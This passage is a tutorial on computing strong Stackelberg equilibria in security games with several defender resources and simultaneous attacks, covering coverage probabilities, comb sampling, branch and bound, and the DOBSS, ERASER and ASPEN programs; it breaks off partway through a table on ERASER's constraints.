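# Computing Strong Stackelberg Equilibria in Security Games with Several Resources by Mixed-Integer Programming

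## The game, the equilibrium and the optimisation tool

A security game is a two-player model from game theory. The defender has too few guards to protect everything of value, so it assigns them at random. The attacker learns the defender's probabilities, but not where the guards are on a given day, and then chooses what to strike. Economists call a game in which one side commits and the other responds a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied this kind of leadership in 1934. The defender wants the probabilities that give the best result after the attacker responds. When the attacker strikes several targets at once, one way to find these probabilities exactly is to solve a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

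### Targets, resources and payoffs

The defender has $n$ targets to protect and $K$ identical resources, with $K$ smaller than $n$. At an airport, the targets might be terminals and the resources police dog units. Each resource guards one target, and a second resource on the same target adds nothing. The attacker makes $L$ attacks at once, each on a different target.

Each target $t$ has four payoffs. If the attacker strikes $t$ while a resource guards it, the defender gets the covered payoff $U_d^c(t)$ and the attacker gets $U_a^c(t)$. If the attacker strikes $t$ while it is unguarded, the defender gets the uncovered payoff $U_d^u(t)$ and the attacker gets $U_a^u(t)$. Kiekintveld, Jain, Pita and colleagues (2009) introduced this compact model in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* and illustrated it with the following target.

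| | Guarded | Unguarded | Payoff difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 | $\Delta U_d(t) = 25$ |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 | $\Delta U_a(t) = 40$ |

The payoff differences in the last column are $\Delta U_d(t) = U_d^c(t) - U_d^u(t)$ and $\Delta U_a(t) = U_a^u(t) - U_a^c(t)$. Both are positive in this model, so a guard on the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The game need not be zero-sum, and the payoffs in the table do not sum to zero in either column.

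Suppose the defender guards target $t$ with probability $c_t$, its coverage. An attack on $t$ is then worth, on average,

$$u_t = U_a^u(t) - c_t\,\Delta U_a(t)$$

to the attacker, and $U_d^u(t) + c_t\,\Delta U_d(t)$ to the defender. For the target in the table, coverage of one half leaves the attacker with an expected 10 and the defender with −7.5. At three quarters the attacker's expected payoff falls to zero, while the defender still loses 1.25 on average if the attack comes.

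The payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is guarded. If terminal 1 is attacked while unguarded, the defender's payoff is the same whether the dogs were in terminal 2 or terminal 3. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, extended the model to an attacker with several simultaneous attacks, and Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, gives the September 2001 attacks and the 2008 attacks in Mumbai as the reason. Payoffs in the extended model are additive, so each player's total is the sum of their payoffs from the attacked targets. If the attacker strikes two copies of the target in the table and only one is guarded, the defender gets 5 − 20 = −15 and the attacker gets −10 + 30 = 20. Additive payoffs cannot represent a case where losing two power lines is far more than twice as bad as losing one.

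The same structure fits less dramatic attackers. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers intruders who disable several servers at once and poachers who keep many snares. The attacker picks the $L$ targets with the highest total expected payoff, and $L$ may change from one round to the next.

The model grew out of practical scheduling. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a system called ARMOR in August 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols, according to *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010). In October 2009, the US Federal Air Marshal Service began limited use of IRIS, which randomises the flights that marshals board.

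### What commitment is worth

A player can benefit from announcing its probabilities, even to an enemy. A game used in Korzhyk's thesis, with two actions on each side, shows why. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

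If both players move at the same time, the leader does better with Up whatever the follower does (1 against 0, or 3 against 2). The follower can work this out, so they play Left. Up and Left is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. The leader gets 1.

Now suppose the leader publicly commits to an action first. If she commits to Down, the follower earns 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so he plays Right and she gets 2. She gives up an action that is better for her in every column, but her commitment changes which column the follower chooses.

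The leader does better still with a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities over her actions. If she plays Up with probability $p$ and Down with probability $1-p$, the follower earns $p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right, so he prefers Right as long as $p$ is below one half. Her expected payoff is $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$ while he plays Right, but only $p$ once he switches to Left.

| Probability of Up | Follower's best response | Leader's expected payoff |
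|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 2 |
| 0.49 | Right | 2.49 |
| 0.499 | Right | 2.499 |
| 0.5 | Left or Right | 0.5 or 2.5 |
| 0.51 | Left | 0.51 |
| 1 | Left | 1 |

The leader's payoff rises towards 2.5 and then drops sharply. At a probability of exactly one half, the follower is indifferent, and if he then plays Right, she gets 2.5, two and a half times her Nash payoff.

In this setting, a leader who commits to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, as von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*. Korzhyk and colleagues give a short argument for the version in which the follower breaks ties in her favour. She can always commit to her Nash equilibrium strategy, and the follower then picks whichever of his best responses she likes most. Committing to a single action can leave her worse off than in equilibrium. A player who must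 announce one move in rock-paper-scissors loses every time, and a guard who always stands at the same door is in much the same position.

The argument assumes that the attacker observes the defender's probabilities. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that surveillance costs money and undercover officers are hard to spot, so some attackers will strike without surveillance, and a simultaneous-move game may describe them better. With a single attack and guards that each cover one target, the defender's optimal commitment is also a Nash strategy, but with several attacks it may not be. The Stackelberg model does, however, require the attacker to know less. He needs to know the defender's probabilities and his own payoffs, but not the defender's payoffs. The defender does need the attacker's payoffs, which in practice she can only estimate.

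### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

A best response to a leader's mixed strategy $x$ is any follower action that earns the follower at least as much against $x$ as every other action does. There may be several. Write $U_d(x,j)$ and $U_a(x,j)$ for the expected payoffs of leader and follower when the leader commits to $x$ and the follower plays $j$. In a security game the leader is the defender, the follower is the attacker, and $j$ is a set of $L$ targets. Let $g$ be a rule that gives the follower's action $g(x)$ for every commitment $x$ the leader might make. The pair $(x, g)$ is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) if it meets three conditions:

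1. The commitment is optimal: $U_d(x, g(x)) \ge U_d(x', g(x'))$ for every alternative commitment $x'$.
2. The follower always best-responds: $U_a(x', g(x')) \ge U_a(x', j)$ for every commitment $x'$ and every action $j$.
3. Ties go to the leader: $U_d(x', g(x')) \ge U_d(x', j)$ for every commitment $x'$ and every best response $j$ to $x'$.

The conditions on the follower cover every commitment $x'$, including those the leader never makes, because she has to know how the follower would answer each alternative to compare it with $x$. In the 2×2 game, the rule $g$ is "Right if $p \le 1/2$, Left otherwise", and the equilibrium commitment is $p = 1/2$.

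Taken together, the conditions reduce to one formula for the leader's value, in which $BR(x)$ stands for the set of best responses to $x$:

$$\max_{x}\ \max_{j \in BR(x)} U_d(x,j).$$

The inner maximum is the tie-breaking rule. It lets an optimiser choose the leader's strategy and the follower's response together, as long as the follower's response is a best response. The mixed-integer programs for security games depend on this.

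### Why the leader gets the benefit of a tie

It is odd to assume that an enemy breaks ties in the defender's favour, but the main reason for doing so is technical. Suppose the follower in the 2×2 game breaks ties against the leader. Then $p = 0.5$ yields 0.5, while 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 yield progressively more. The leader has no best commitment, because for any $p$ below one half, a slightly larger one that is still below one half is better. Game theorists call this pessimistic version a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, and it can fail to exist for this reason, whereas a strong equilibrium always exists.

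The usual defence of the assumption is that the leader loses almost nothing without it. By playing 0.499 instead of 0.5, she makes Right the follower's only best response and gives up a thousandth. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) showed that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which is a single number for almost all games. In those games, she can get as close as she likes to the optimistic value even if the follower breaks ties against her.

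In a security game, if the attacker is indifferent between several targets and the defender wants him to strike $t$, she can make $t$ strictly the most attractive by slightly lowering its coverage. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2019) proved that this works for a single attack when each guard can cover a single target and $t$ has some coverage. With several attacks, the defender can do the same to every tied target she wants him to strike, as long as each has some coverage.

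The tie-breaking assumption can fail badly when guards cover fixed groups of targets. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a single patrol covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone. The attacker gains 1, 2, 3 or 4 from hitting the corresponding target if it is unguarded, and loses 1, 2, 3 or 8 if it is guarded. The defender gets 100 for catching him at target 2 and nothing if he strikes there unopposed. If she splits the patrol evenly, he expects zero from each of targets 1, 2 and 3, and the tie-breaking rule sends him to target 2, for a defender payoff of 50. No small change of strategy will make him choose target 2. If she sends the patrol to the group of three slightly more often, he expects a loss at all three and attacks target 1, where he loses least. If she sends it there slightly less often, he attacks target 3, where he gains most. Either way, the defender gets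 about zero. The best she can dependably reach is about 8.8, by sending the patrol to target 4 with a probability just under 5/14 so that he strikes there. In random games with group schedules and three to five patrols, Guo and colleagues found that the SSE payoff was higher than the defender could secure in 18 to 38 percent of cases, depending on the setting. The model in this section, with one guard per target, avoids the problem apart from the coverage condition.

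Even where the adjustment works, a small mistake by the follower near the optimum can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that in almost all games the leader's optimal commitment is unique and is either a single action, with no harmful tie, or a mixture at which the follower has another best response that leaves the leader strictly worse off. The 2×2 game has a mixed optimum, and at $p = 0.5$ the harmful response reduces her payoff by 2. At $p = 0.499$ a follower who plays Left by mistake loses only 0.002, while she still loses 2. A leader who doubts that the follower will compute his best response correctly would prefer $p = 0.4$, where the same mistake reduces his payoff by 0.2 and her value is 2.4 if he responds correctly.

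"Almost all games" here means games with randomly drawn payoffs. A security game with more than two targets repeats the same few payoffs throughout its payoff table, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Optimal solutions in security games still normally involve ties because of the way they are computed.

### One linear program for each response

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The allowed points form a region with flat sides, and if the region has corners and a best value exists, at least one corner attains it. Some algorithms therefore move from corner to corner, while others approach a best point through the interior. They routinely solve programs with many thousands of variables.

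The search for an SSE is not one linear program, because the leader's payoff jumps whenever the follower changes his response. Conitzer and Sandholm described the way round this in 2006. Fix a follower action $j$ and ask for the best commitment among those to which $j$ is a best response. With $j$ fixed nothing jumps, and the problem is linear. Let $x_i$ be the probability of the leader's action $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ be the payoffs of leader and follower when they play $i$ and $j$. For each $j$, solve

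$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_i x_i A_{ij} \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_i x_i B_{ij} \ \ge\ \sum_i x_i B_{ik} \quad \text{for every follower action } k, \\
& \sum_i x_i = 1, \qquad x_i \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The inequalities ensure that $j$ is a best response. Some of these programs may have no solution, because no commitment makes $j$ a best response. The solvable program with the highest value gives the equilibrium commitment.

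The 2×2 game has two programs, one for each follower response. With the response fixed at Right, the leader maximises $2 + p$ subject to $1 - p \ge p$, and gets 2.5 at $p = 1/2$. With the response fixed at Left, she maximises $p$ subject to $p \ge 1 - p$, and gets 1 at $p = 1$. The larger value, 2.5, is her payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

The method is correct because the best value among the programs equals the leader's optimal payoff. Among the follower's best responses, there is always a single action that serves the leader at least as well as any mixture of them. An optimal commitment can therefore be paired with a single action $j$, and it is feasible in the program for $j$. Conversely, the leader can achieve the value of every feasible program, because $j$ is a best response at its solution and the follower breaks ties in her favour. The optimum of the Right program lies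 at the corner $p = 1/2$, where the inequality comparing Right with Left binds. The follower is indifferent between the two actions there, and if the leader went any further to raise her payoff, he would switch to Left.

Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, so the whole method also runs in polynomial time.

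Researchers still use the method directly. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) computes the defender's strategy by solving one linear program for each candidate attacker response and keeping the best solution.

Solving one linear program for each attacker response becomes difficult when the payoff table is large. With 100 targets and 10 resources, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues count $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ ways to place the resources, each of which would need its own probability $x_i$. One coverage number per target replaces all these probabilities. The number of attacker responses is harder to reduce. A single attack on 100 targets gives only 100 responses, each with a small linear program, but five simultaneous attacks give 75,287,520 possible sets of targets, each with its own linear program.

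### Whole-number variables and branch and bound

A MILP combines all these cases into one problem. It adds binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1, to the continuous variables of a linear program. A binary variable represents a yes-or-no choice. In the security game, the attack variable $a_t$ is 1 if the attacker strikes target $t$ and 0 otherwise.

Binary variables destroy the flat-sided region that makes linear programs easy, and rounding does not bring it back. Take a defender with a budget of 8 who can build any of three guard posts. They cost 5, 4 and 3 and bring benefits of 11, 7 and 5. With $y_i = 1$ if she builds post $i$, the problem is

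$$\text{maximise}\ \ 11y_1 + 7y_2 + 5y_3 \quad\text{subject to}\quad 5y_1 + 4y_2 + 3y_3 \le 8, \quad y_1, y_2, y_3 \in \{0,1\}.$$

The linear relaxation is the same program without the whole-number requirement, so each $y_i$ can be anything between 0 and 1. Its best solution comes from taking posts in order of benefit per unit of cost, which gives all of post 1 and, with the 3 units left over, three quarters of post 2, for a value of $11 + 5.25 = 16.25$. This plan cannot be carried out because a post cannot be partly built. Rounding up exceeds the budget, and rounding down leaves only post 1, worth 11. But every whole-number solution is also allowed in the relaxation, so none can be worth more than 16.25.

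Branch and bound turns such bounds into a proof. Since $y_2$ came out fractional, split the problem in two.

With $y_2 = 0$, the relaxation's optimal solution is to build posts 1 and 3, which costs exactly 8 and has a value of 16. Its variables are all whole numbers, so it is a feasible plan, and the best found so far.

With $y_2 = 1$, 4 units of budget remain, so the relaxation includes four fifths of post 1 and has value $7 + 8.8 = 15.8$. Every plan that includes post 2 is therefore worth at most 15.8. The best plan found so far is worth 16, so the branch can be discarded without further splitting.

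Posts 1 and 3 are optimal. Three linear programs settled it, where a full list would have had eight combinations. (The benefits are whole numbers, so the first bound of 16.25 already ruled out anything above 16, and an alert solver would have stopped one program earlier.)

On larger problems, the solver likewise keeps track of the best whole-number solution found so far and the highest bound among the branches still open. The difference between that solution's value and the bound is called the gap, and it tells a user who stops early how far the solution could be from optimal. When the gap reaches zero, the solution is optimal. In the worst case, the bounds never eliminate any branches, and the number of branches doubles with each binary variable.

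Once every $a_t$ in the security game is fixed at 0 or 1, the remaining problem is the linear program in the coverage probabilities for that response. Branch and bound therefore finds the same optimum as solving one program per response, while skipping most of the programs. With 100 targets and five attacks, the branch $a_t = 1$ for a single target contains 3,764,376 responses. If the relaxation of that branch has a lower value than a commitment the solver has already found, solving that one linear program rules them all out. The number of programs skipped depends on how close the relaxation's value is to the true optimum, and this closeness can differ greatly between two exact formulations of the same game.

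## Replacing assignments of resources by coverage probabilities

With $K$ identical guards and $n$ targets, a defender who uses all her guards has "$n$ choose $K$" possible assignments:

$$\binom{n}{K} = \frac{n!}{K!\,(n-K)!}.$$

The dog units at Los Angeles airport had roughly 800 possible assignments, few enough to list. Ten guards can be assigned to 100 targets in about 17 trillion ($1.7 \times 10^{13}$) ways, so a single mixed strategy would fill about 138 terabytes at eight bytes per probability. The payoff table is larger still, because it has an entry for every combination of assignment and attack. It would have $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ entries per player for one attack, and about $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ for five simultaneous attacks.

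But four payoffs per target, or 400 numbers here, determine the whole game. The coverages $c_t$ can replace the full mixed strategy because expected payoffs depend on that strategy only through the coverages, and because $K$ identical guards can achieve any coverages that add up to at most $K$.

### Why the coverages are enough

Let $S$ be the set of targets that the guards cover on a given day, and $x_S$ the probability of that assignment. The coverage of target $t$ is the total probability of the assignments that include it, $c_t = \sum_{S \ni t} x_S$. Suppose the attacker strikes the targets in the set $j$. With additive payoffs, the defender gets the uncovered payoff of every attacked target, plus the payoff difference $\Delta U_d(t)$ wherever a guard is present. Her expected payoff is therefore

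$$
\begin{aligned}
U_d(x,j) &= \sum_S x_S\Big(\sum_{t\in j} U_d^u(t) + \sum_{t\in j\cap S}\Delta U_d(t)\Big)\\
&= \sum_{t\in j}\Big(U_d^u(t) + \Delta U_d(t)\sum_{S\ni t}x_S\Big)
= \sum_{t\in j}\big(U_d^u(t) + c_t\,\Delta U_d(t)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line reorders the sum and uses that the $x_S$ add up to 1. The same steps show that the attacker's payoff is $\sum_{t\in j} u_t$. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, writes out this calculation for a single attack, and Korzhyk states the result for several attacks. Since the attacker's payoffs depend on the lottery only through the coverages, so do his best responses, and two lotteries with the same coverages therefore give both players the same payoffs.

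The calculation does not require the guards' positions to be independent. Suppose the attacker strikes two copies of the target from the earlier payoff table, each guarded with probability one half. For each copy, the defender gets 5 if it is guarded and −20 if it is not. If she guards both or neither with equal probability, she gets 10 or −40, which averages −15. If she always guards exactly one, she gets −15 every time. A cautious defender might prefer the second option, but the model considers only expected payoffs.

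The equality breaks down once payoffs stop being additive. If losing both targets together cost the defender an extra 30, the first lottery would average −30 and the second would still give −15, so the coverages would no longer determine her payoff. Computing equilibria in general non-additive games is NP-hard, as Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Additive Security Games*, report from earlier work. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.)

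Xu also excludes games in which the attacker travels a route and the defender tries to stop him somewhere along it. If he must pass two checkpoints, each staffed half the time, he gets through with probability one half when the police always staff both or neither, and never when they always staff exactly one. Tsai, Yin and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Security*, used a small approximate model of a city's road network and then mapped its solutions back to real allocations. They proved the mapping correct only under certain assumptions.

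### Every coverage vector within the budget is achievable

A lottery over assignments of $K$ guards always produces coverages between 0 and 1 with a total of at most $K$, since no single assignment covers more than $K$ targets. The converse is less obvious. For any numbers with

$$0 \le c_t \le 1 \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad \sum_t c_t \le K,$$

some lottery over assignments of $K$ identical guards produces exactly these coverages.

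Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues prove this by examining the corners of the region that these inequalities define. The region is bounded and has flat sides, so each of its points is a weighted average of corners, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. If every corner is a vector of zeros and ones with at most $K$ ones, each is an assignment, and the weights are the probabilities of the lottery.

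At a corner of a region in $n$ dimensions, at least $n$ independent constraints hold with equality. Each target gives at most one of these equalities, because its coverage cannot be both 0 and 1. The only other one can come from the limit on total coverage.

- If the total is not among the $n$ equalities, all $n$ coverages are 0 or 1.
- If it is, then $n-1$ coverages are 0 or 1, and the last one equals $K$ minus a whole number. It is therefore whole itself, and as it lies between 0 and 1, it must be one or the other.

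In both cases every entry is 0 or 1, and because the entries add up to at most $K$, at most $K$ of them are 1. The proof works only if $K$ is a whole number. If $K$ were 1.5, for example, $(1, 0.5, 0)$ would be a corner, but it is not an assignment.

The lottery never needs more than $n+1$ assignments when there are $n$ targets, by a general theorem that Xu applies to these games. A defender with 100 targets therefore needs at most 101 of her 17 trillion assignments.

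### Turning coverages into a lottery

Take three targets with coverages 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 and two guards. The coverages add up to exactly 2, so both guards work every day and the possible assignments are the three pairs. Their probabilities must satisfy

$$x_{12} + x_{13} = 0.5, \qquad x_{12} + x_{23} = 0.8, \qquad x_{13} + x_{23} = 0.7.$$

Adding the three equations shows that the probabilities sum to 1. Target 1 has no guard exactly when the guards are at 2 and 3, so $x_{23} = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. In the same way $x_{13} = 1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ and $x_{12} = 1 - 0.7 = 0.3$.

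Solving equations works here because there are only three pairs. With 100 targets and 10 guards, the equations would have 17 trillion unknowns and the saving would be lost. A method called comb sampling avoids them:

1. Lay the coverages end to end on a line. Target 1 takes up the stretch from 0 to 0.5, target 2 the stretch from 0.5 to 1.3, and target 3 the stretch from 1.3 to 2.
2. Draw a random number $r$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
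3. Find the stretches that contain $r$ and $r+1$, and send a guard to each of those two targets.

| Random number $r$ | Target at $r$ | Target at $r+1$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

If the defender draws $r = 0.42$, the guards go to targets 1 and 3. No target can get both guards, because the two points are 1 apart and no stretch is longer than 1. As $r$ runs from 0 to 1, the two points together pass over the whole line once, so each target gets a guard with probability equal to the length of its stretch. For $K$ guards the points are $r, r+1, \dots, r+K-1$. If the coverages add up to less than $K$, the last point sometimes falls beyond the end of the line and a guard stays idle. The method works for any coverages within the budget, so it gives a second proof of the theorem.

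Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, construct the lottery from a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann. They start from a table with a row for each guard and a column for each target. The entries are the probabilities of sending that guard to that target. One such table for the example is:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
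|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guard B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Every row and column sums to at most 1. By the theorem, any such table is a weighted average of tables of zeros and ones with at most a single one in each row and column. Each of these is an assignment that sends each guard to at most one target and puts at most one guard on each target. In the example, the weights are 0.3 for A at 1 and B at 2, 0.2 for A at 1 and B at 3, and 0.5 for A at 2 and B at 3, which is the lottery found above. The number of assignments in the average grows at most with $(K+n)^2$, and the time to compute them grows at most with $(K+n)^{4.5}$.

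This method is slower than the comb, but it also handles guards with different abilities. Guard B never goes to target 1 in the table, so the same lottery would work if he could not go there. With such restrictions, the limit on total coverage is no longer enough, because two guards who can reach only targets 1 and 2 cannot cover target 3. The defender then has to choose the entries of the table directly, which means up to $nK$ numbers instead of $n$.

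### Lotteries with the same coverages

Only one lottery gives the coverages in the example, but usually many lotteries give the same coverages. With two guards and four targets, each covered with probability one half, the comb selects either targets 1 and 3 or targets 2 and 4, each pair with probability one half. Drawing all six pairs with equal probability gives the same coverages. The model treats the two lotteries as equivalent because the attacker commits to his targets before he sees any guard. If he saw a guard at target 1 beforehand, he could infer under the comb lottery that targets 2 and 4 are unguarded. Under the six-pair lottery, each of the other three targets would still have a guard with probability one third.

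Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017) study this problem in wildlife protection in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*. In their example, two rangers protect four areas in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, using a lottery over only three patrol plans. A poacher who watches one area in the morning can always find an unprotected one in the afternoon. To address this, they keep the optimal coverages and, among the lotteries that produce them, choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Drawing from that lottery exactly is intractable in general, but they give efficient algorithms for some special cases.

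### Guards who cover several targets at once

An air marshal flies a tour and so covers several flights together. Such a set of targets is a schedule, and schedules can make a coverage vector impossible even when it respects the budget. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues give the example of one guard, three targets and two schedules, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Coverages of one half for targets 1 and 3 and zero for target 2 are out of reach, because both schedules include target 2. (The difficulty disappears if the guard may skip part of his schedule, as Korzhyk and colleagues assume for some of their results.)

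To handle schedules, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues extended their program for single-target guards into ERASER-C. It has a variable $q_s$ for the probability that some guard takes schedule $s$. The coverage of a target is the sum of $q_s$ over the schedules that contain it. No target's coverage may exceed 1, and the $q_s$ may add up to at most the number of guards. When guards differ, each type has its own variables and limit.

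These constraints exclude the impossible vector above but still allow other impossible ones. A counterexample from Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr has four targets and two guards. Guard A can take {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and guard B can take {1, 4} or {2, 3}. If each guard takes each of his schedules half the time, the constraints allow a coverage of 1 at every target. But either of A's schedules shares a target with either of B's, so the guards always cover three targets and miss one. If the four targets are equally valuable, the defender can at best cover each with probability 0.75. With the payoffs from the earlier table, she would expect 5 from an attack but get −1.25 on average.

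*Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) points out that, in general, the achievable coverage vectors form the region whose corners are the feasible assignments, while the vectors that satisfy the simple constraints typically form a larger region. The two regions are the same when the guards are identical and each protects one target.

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr determined when the defender's optimal strategy can be computed in polynomial time. The column for bipartite pairs is for games in which the targets fall into two groups and every schedule includes at most one target from each, such as an outbound and a return flight.

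| | One target per guard | Pairs, bipartite | Any pairs | Three or more targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical guards | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Differing guards | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The hardness results hold even in zero-sum games. For schedules of three targets, the proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some of the sets in a given collection of three-element sets cover every element exactly once, which is known to be hard. Each element becomes a target, each set becomes a schedule, and the defender gets one guard for every three elements. She can protect every target with certainty only if an exact cover exists, so an algorithm that solved the game would also solve the covering problem.

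When the guards are identical and the pairs of targets they can cover are arbitrary, coverage probabilities that satisfy the simple constraints may be impossible to achieve, but the game can still be solved in polynomial time. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr return to one variable per assignment and avoid listing all the variables by repeatedly solving a problem of matching targets in pairs.

Xu considered the problem of finding the feasible assignment that covers the most weight when each target has a non-negative weight, and found that, for a given set of feasible assignments, the security game is solvable in polynomial time exactly when this simpler problem is. With $K$ identical guards who cover one target each, the solution is to cover the $K$ heaviest targets. With large schedules, the simpler problem becomes maximum coverage, which is NP-hard. Clanin and Bhattacharya cite work by Letchford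 and Conitzer from 2013 that gives polynomial-time algorithms for some larger schedules, namely patrols that follow paths in certain simple networks.

All of this assumes a single attack. With several simultaneous attacks, even the problem in the first entry of the table becomes NP-hard. The difficulty then comes from the attacker's choice of targets, since the defender's lottery is as easy to construct as before.

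### Generating schedules only as needed

The air marshals' scheduling system IRIS used ERASER-C for international trips with one departure and one return. In *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules*, Jain, Kardeş and colleagues show how it fails on other tours. Five flights form a ring, each tour covers two neighbouring flights, and there are three marshals, with at most one allowed on a flight. Only two marshals can then fly at a time, so they cover four of the five flights, and the best coverage probability is 0.8 for each. ERASER-C returns a probability of 1 for each. In their example the defender gets 1 if a marshal is on the attacked flight and −5 if not, so her expected payoff is −0.2 instead of the 1 that ERASER-C's coverage implies.

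Their own algorithm, ASPEN, works with joint schedules, which are complete assignments of all marshals to tours, so every solution is a lottery the defender can carry out. With 100 flights, tours of three flights and 10 marshals, there could be 100,000 tours and about $3 \times 10^{43}$ joint schedules. But an optimal lottery needs few of them, and ASPEN generates them one at a time, a technique called column generation. For a given attacked target, it first solves the linear program with a handful of joint schedules. This gives a dual value for each constraint, which measures how much the optimum would change if the constraint were slightly looser. ASPEN uses these values to calculate how much the defender would gain by giving some probability to a joint schedule outside the program. It finds the one with the largest gain by solving a network problem, in which marshals flow from a source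 through the flights of their tours to a sink, with at most one marshal per flight. It adds that joint schedule and solves the linear program again, repeating these steps until no joint schedule offers a gain. The solution is then optimal for the full list. ASPEN does this for different attacked targets within a branch-and-bound search. Jain, Kardeş and colleagues found that the usual linear relaxation made this search slow, so they took their bounds from a simplified game that ignores most of the scheduling constraints.

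## The program for an attacker who strikes one target

When the attacker strikes only one target, solving one linear program for each of the $n$ targets works well, and a MILP offers little advantage. But the MILP is the formulation that extends to several attacks, and it is easiest to understand in the single-target case.

### DOBSS and the full payoff table

ARMOR, the scheduling system at Los Angeles airport, ran on DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), a program that Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues presented in *Playing Games for Security* (2008). They wrote it for a defender who does not know which of several types of attacker she faces, but one type is enough to show how it works.

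As before, $x_i$ is the probability of the defender's assignment $i$, $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ are the payoffs of defender and attacker when he strikes target $j$, and $a_j$ is the attack variable for that target. Let $k$ be the most he can earn. His choice is a best response if, for every target $j$,

$$k \ \ge\ \sum_i B_{ij}x_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_j\Big(k - \sum_i B_{ij}x_i\Big) = 0 .$$

The inequality makes $k$ at least as large as the attacker's payoff from any target, and the equation makes the payoff from the struck target equal to $k$. Paruchuri and colleagues derive both from linear programming. The attacker's choice is a small linear program, $k$ is the variable of its dual, and the equation is the complementary slackness condition that links the two programs.

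The equation multiplies unknowns, which a linear program does not allow. Because $a_j$ can only be 0 or 1, the inequality $k - \sum_i B_{ij}x_i \le (1-a_j)M$ can replace it. The big-M constant $M$ is so large that the inequality has no effect when $a_j = 0$.

The defender's expected payoff, $\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}x_i a_j$, contains products too. DOBSS gives each product its own continuous variable $z_{ij}$:

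$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} z_{ij}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{i,j} z_{ij} = 1, \qquad \sum_i z_{ij} \ge a_j \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_j a_j = 1,\\
& 0 \le k - \sum_i B_{ij}\sum_h z_{ih} \le (1-a_j)M \ \text{ for every } j,\\
& 0 \le z_{ij} \le 1, \qquad a_j \in \{0,1\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The entry $z_{ij}$ must equal $x_i a_j$. The entries in the struck target's column add up to at least 1, and all the entries in the table add up to exactly 1, so every other column contains only zeros. The struck column therefore contains the whole lottery, and its entry in row $i$ is $\sum_h z_{ih} = x_i$.

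The program has only one binary variable per target, but it also has a variable $z_{ij}$ for every cell of the payoff table, so it is too large to write down for 100 targets and 10 guards.

### ERASER

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues removed the lottery. Their program, ERASER (Efficient Randomized Allocation of SEcurity Resources), uses one coverage $c_t$ per target. Write $U_d(t,c) = U_d^u(t) + c_t\,\Delta U_d(t)$ for the defender's expected payoff from an attack on $t$. The program is

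$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & d\\
\text{subject to}\quad & a_t \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_t a_t = 1,\\
& 0 \le c_t \le 1, \qquad \sum_t c_t \le K,\\
& d - U_d(t,c) \le (1-a_t)M \ \text{ for every } t,\\
& 0 \le k - u_t \le (1-a_t)M \ \text{ for every } t.
\end{aligned}
$$

The program has $n$ binary variables and $n+2$ continuous ones, so a game with 100 targets has 202 variables regardless of the number of guards. The first two lines make the attacker choose exactly one target and keep the defender within her budget. The remaining constraints depend on whether the attacker strikes target $t$.

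| Constraint | If $a_t = 1$ | If $a_t = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $d - U_d(t,c) \le (1-a_t)M$ | $d$ is at most what the defender expects from an attack on $t$ | No effect |
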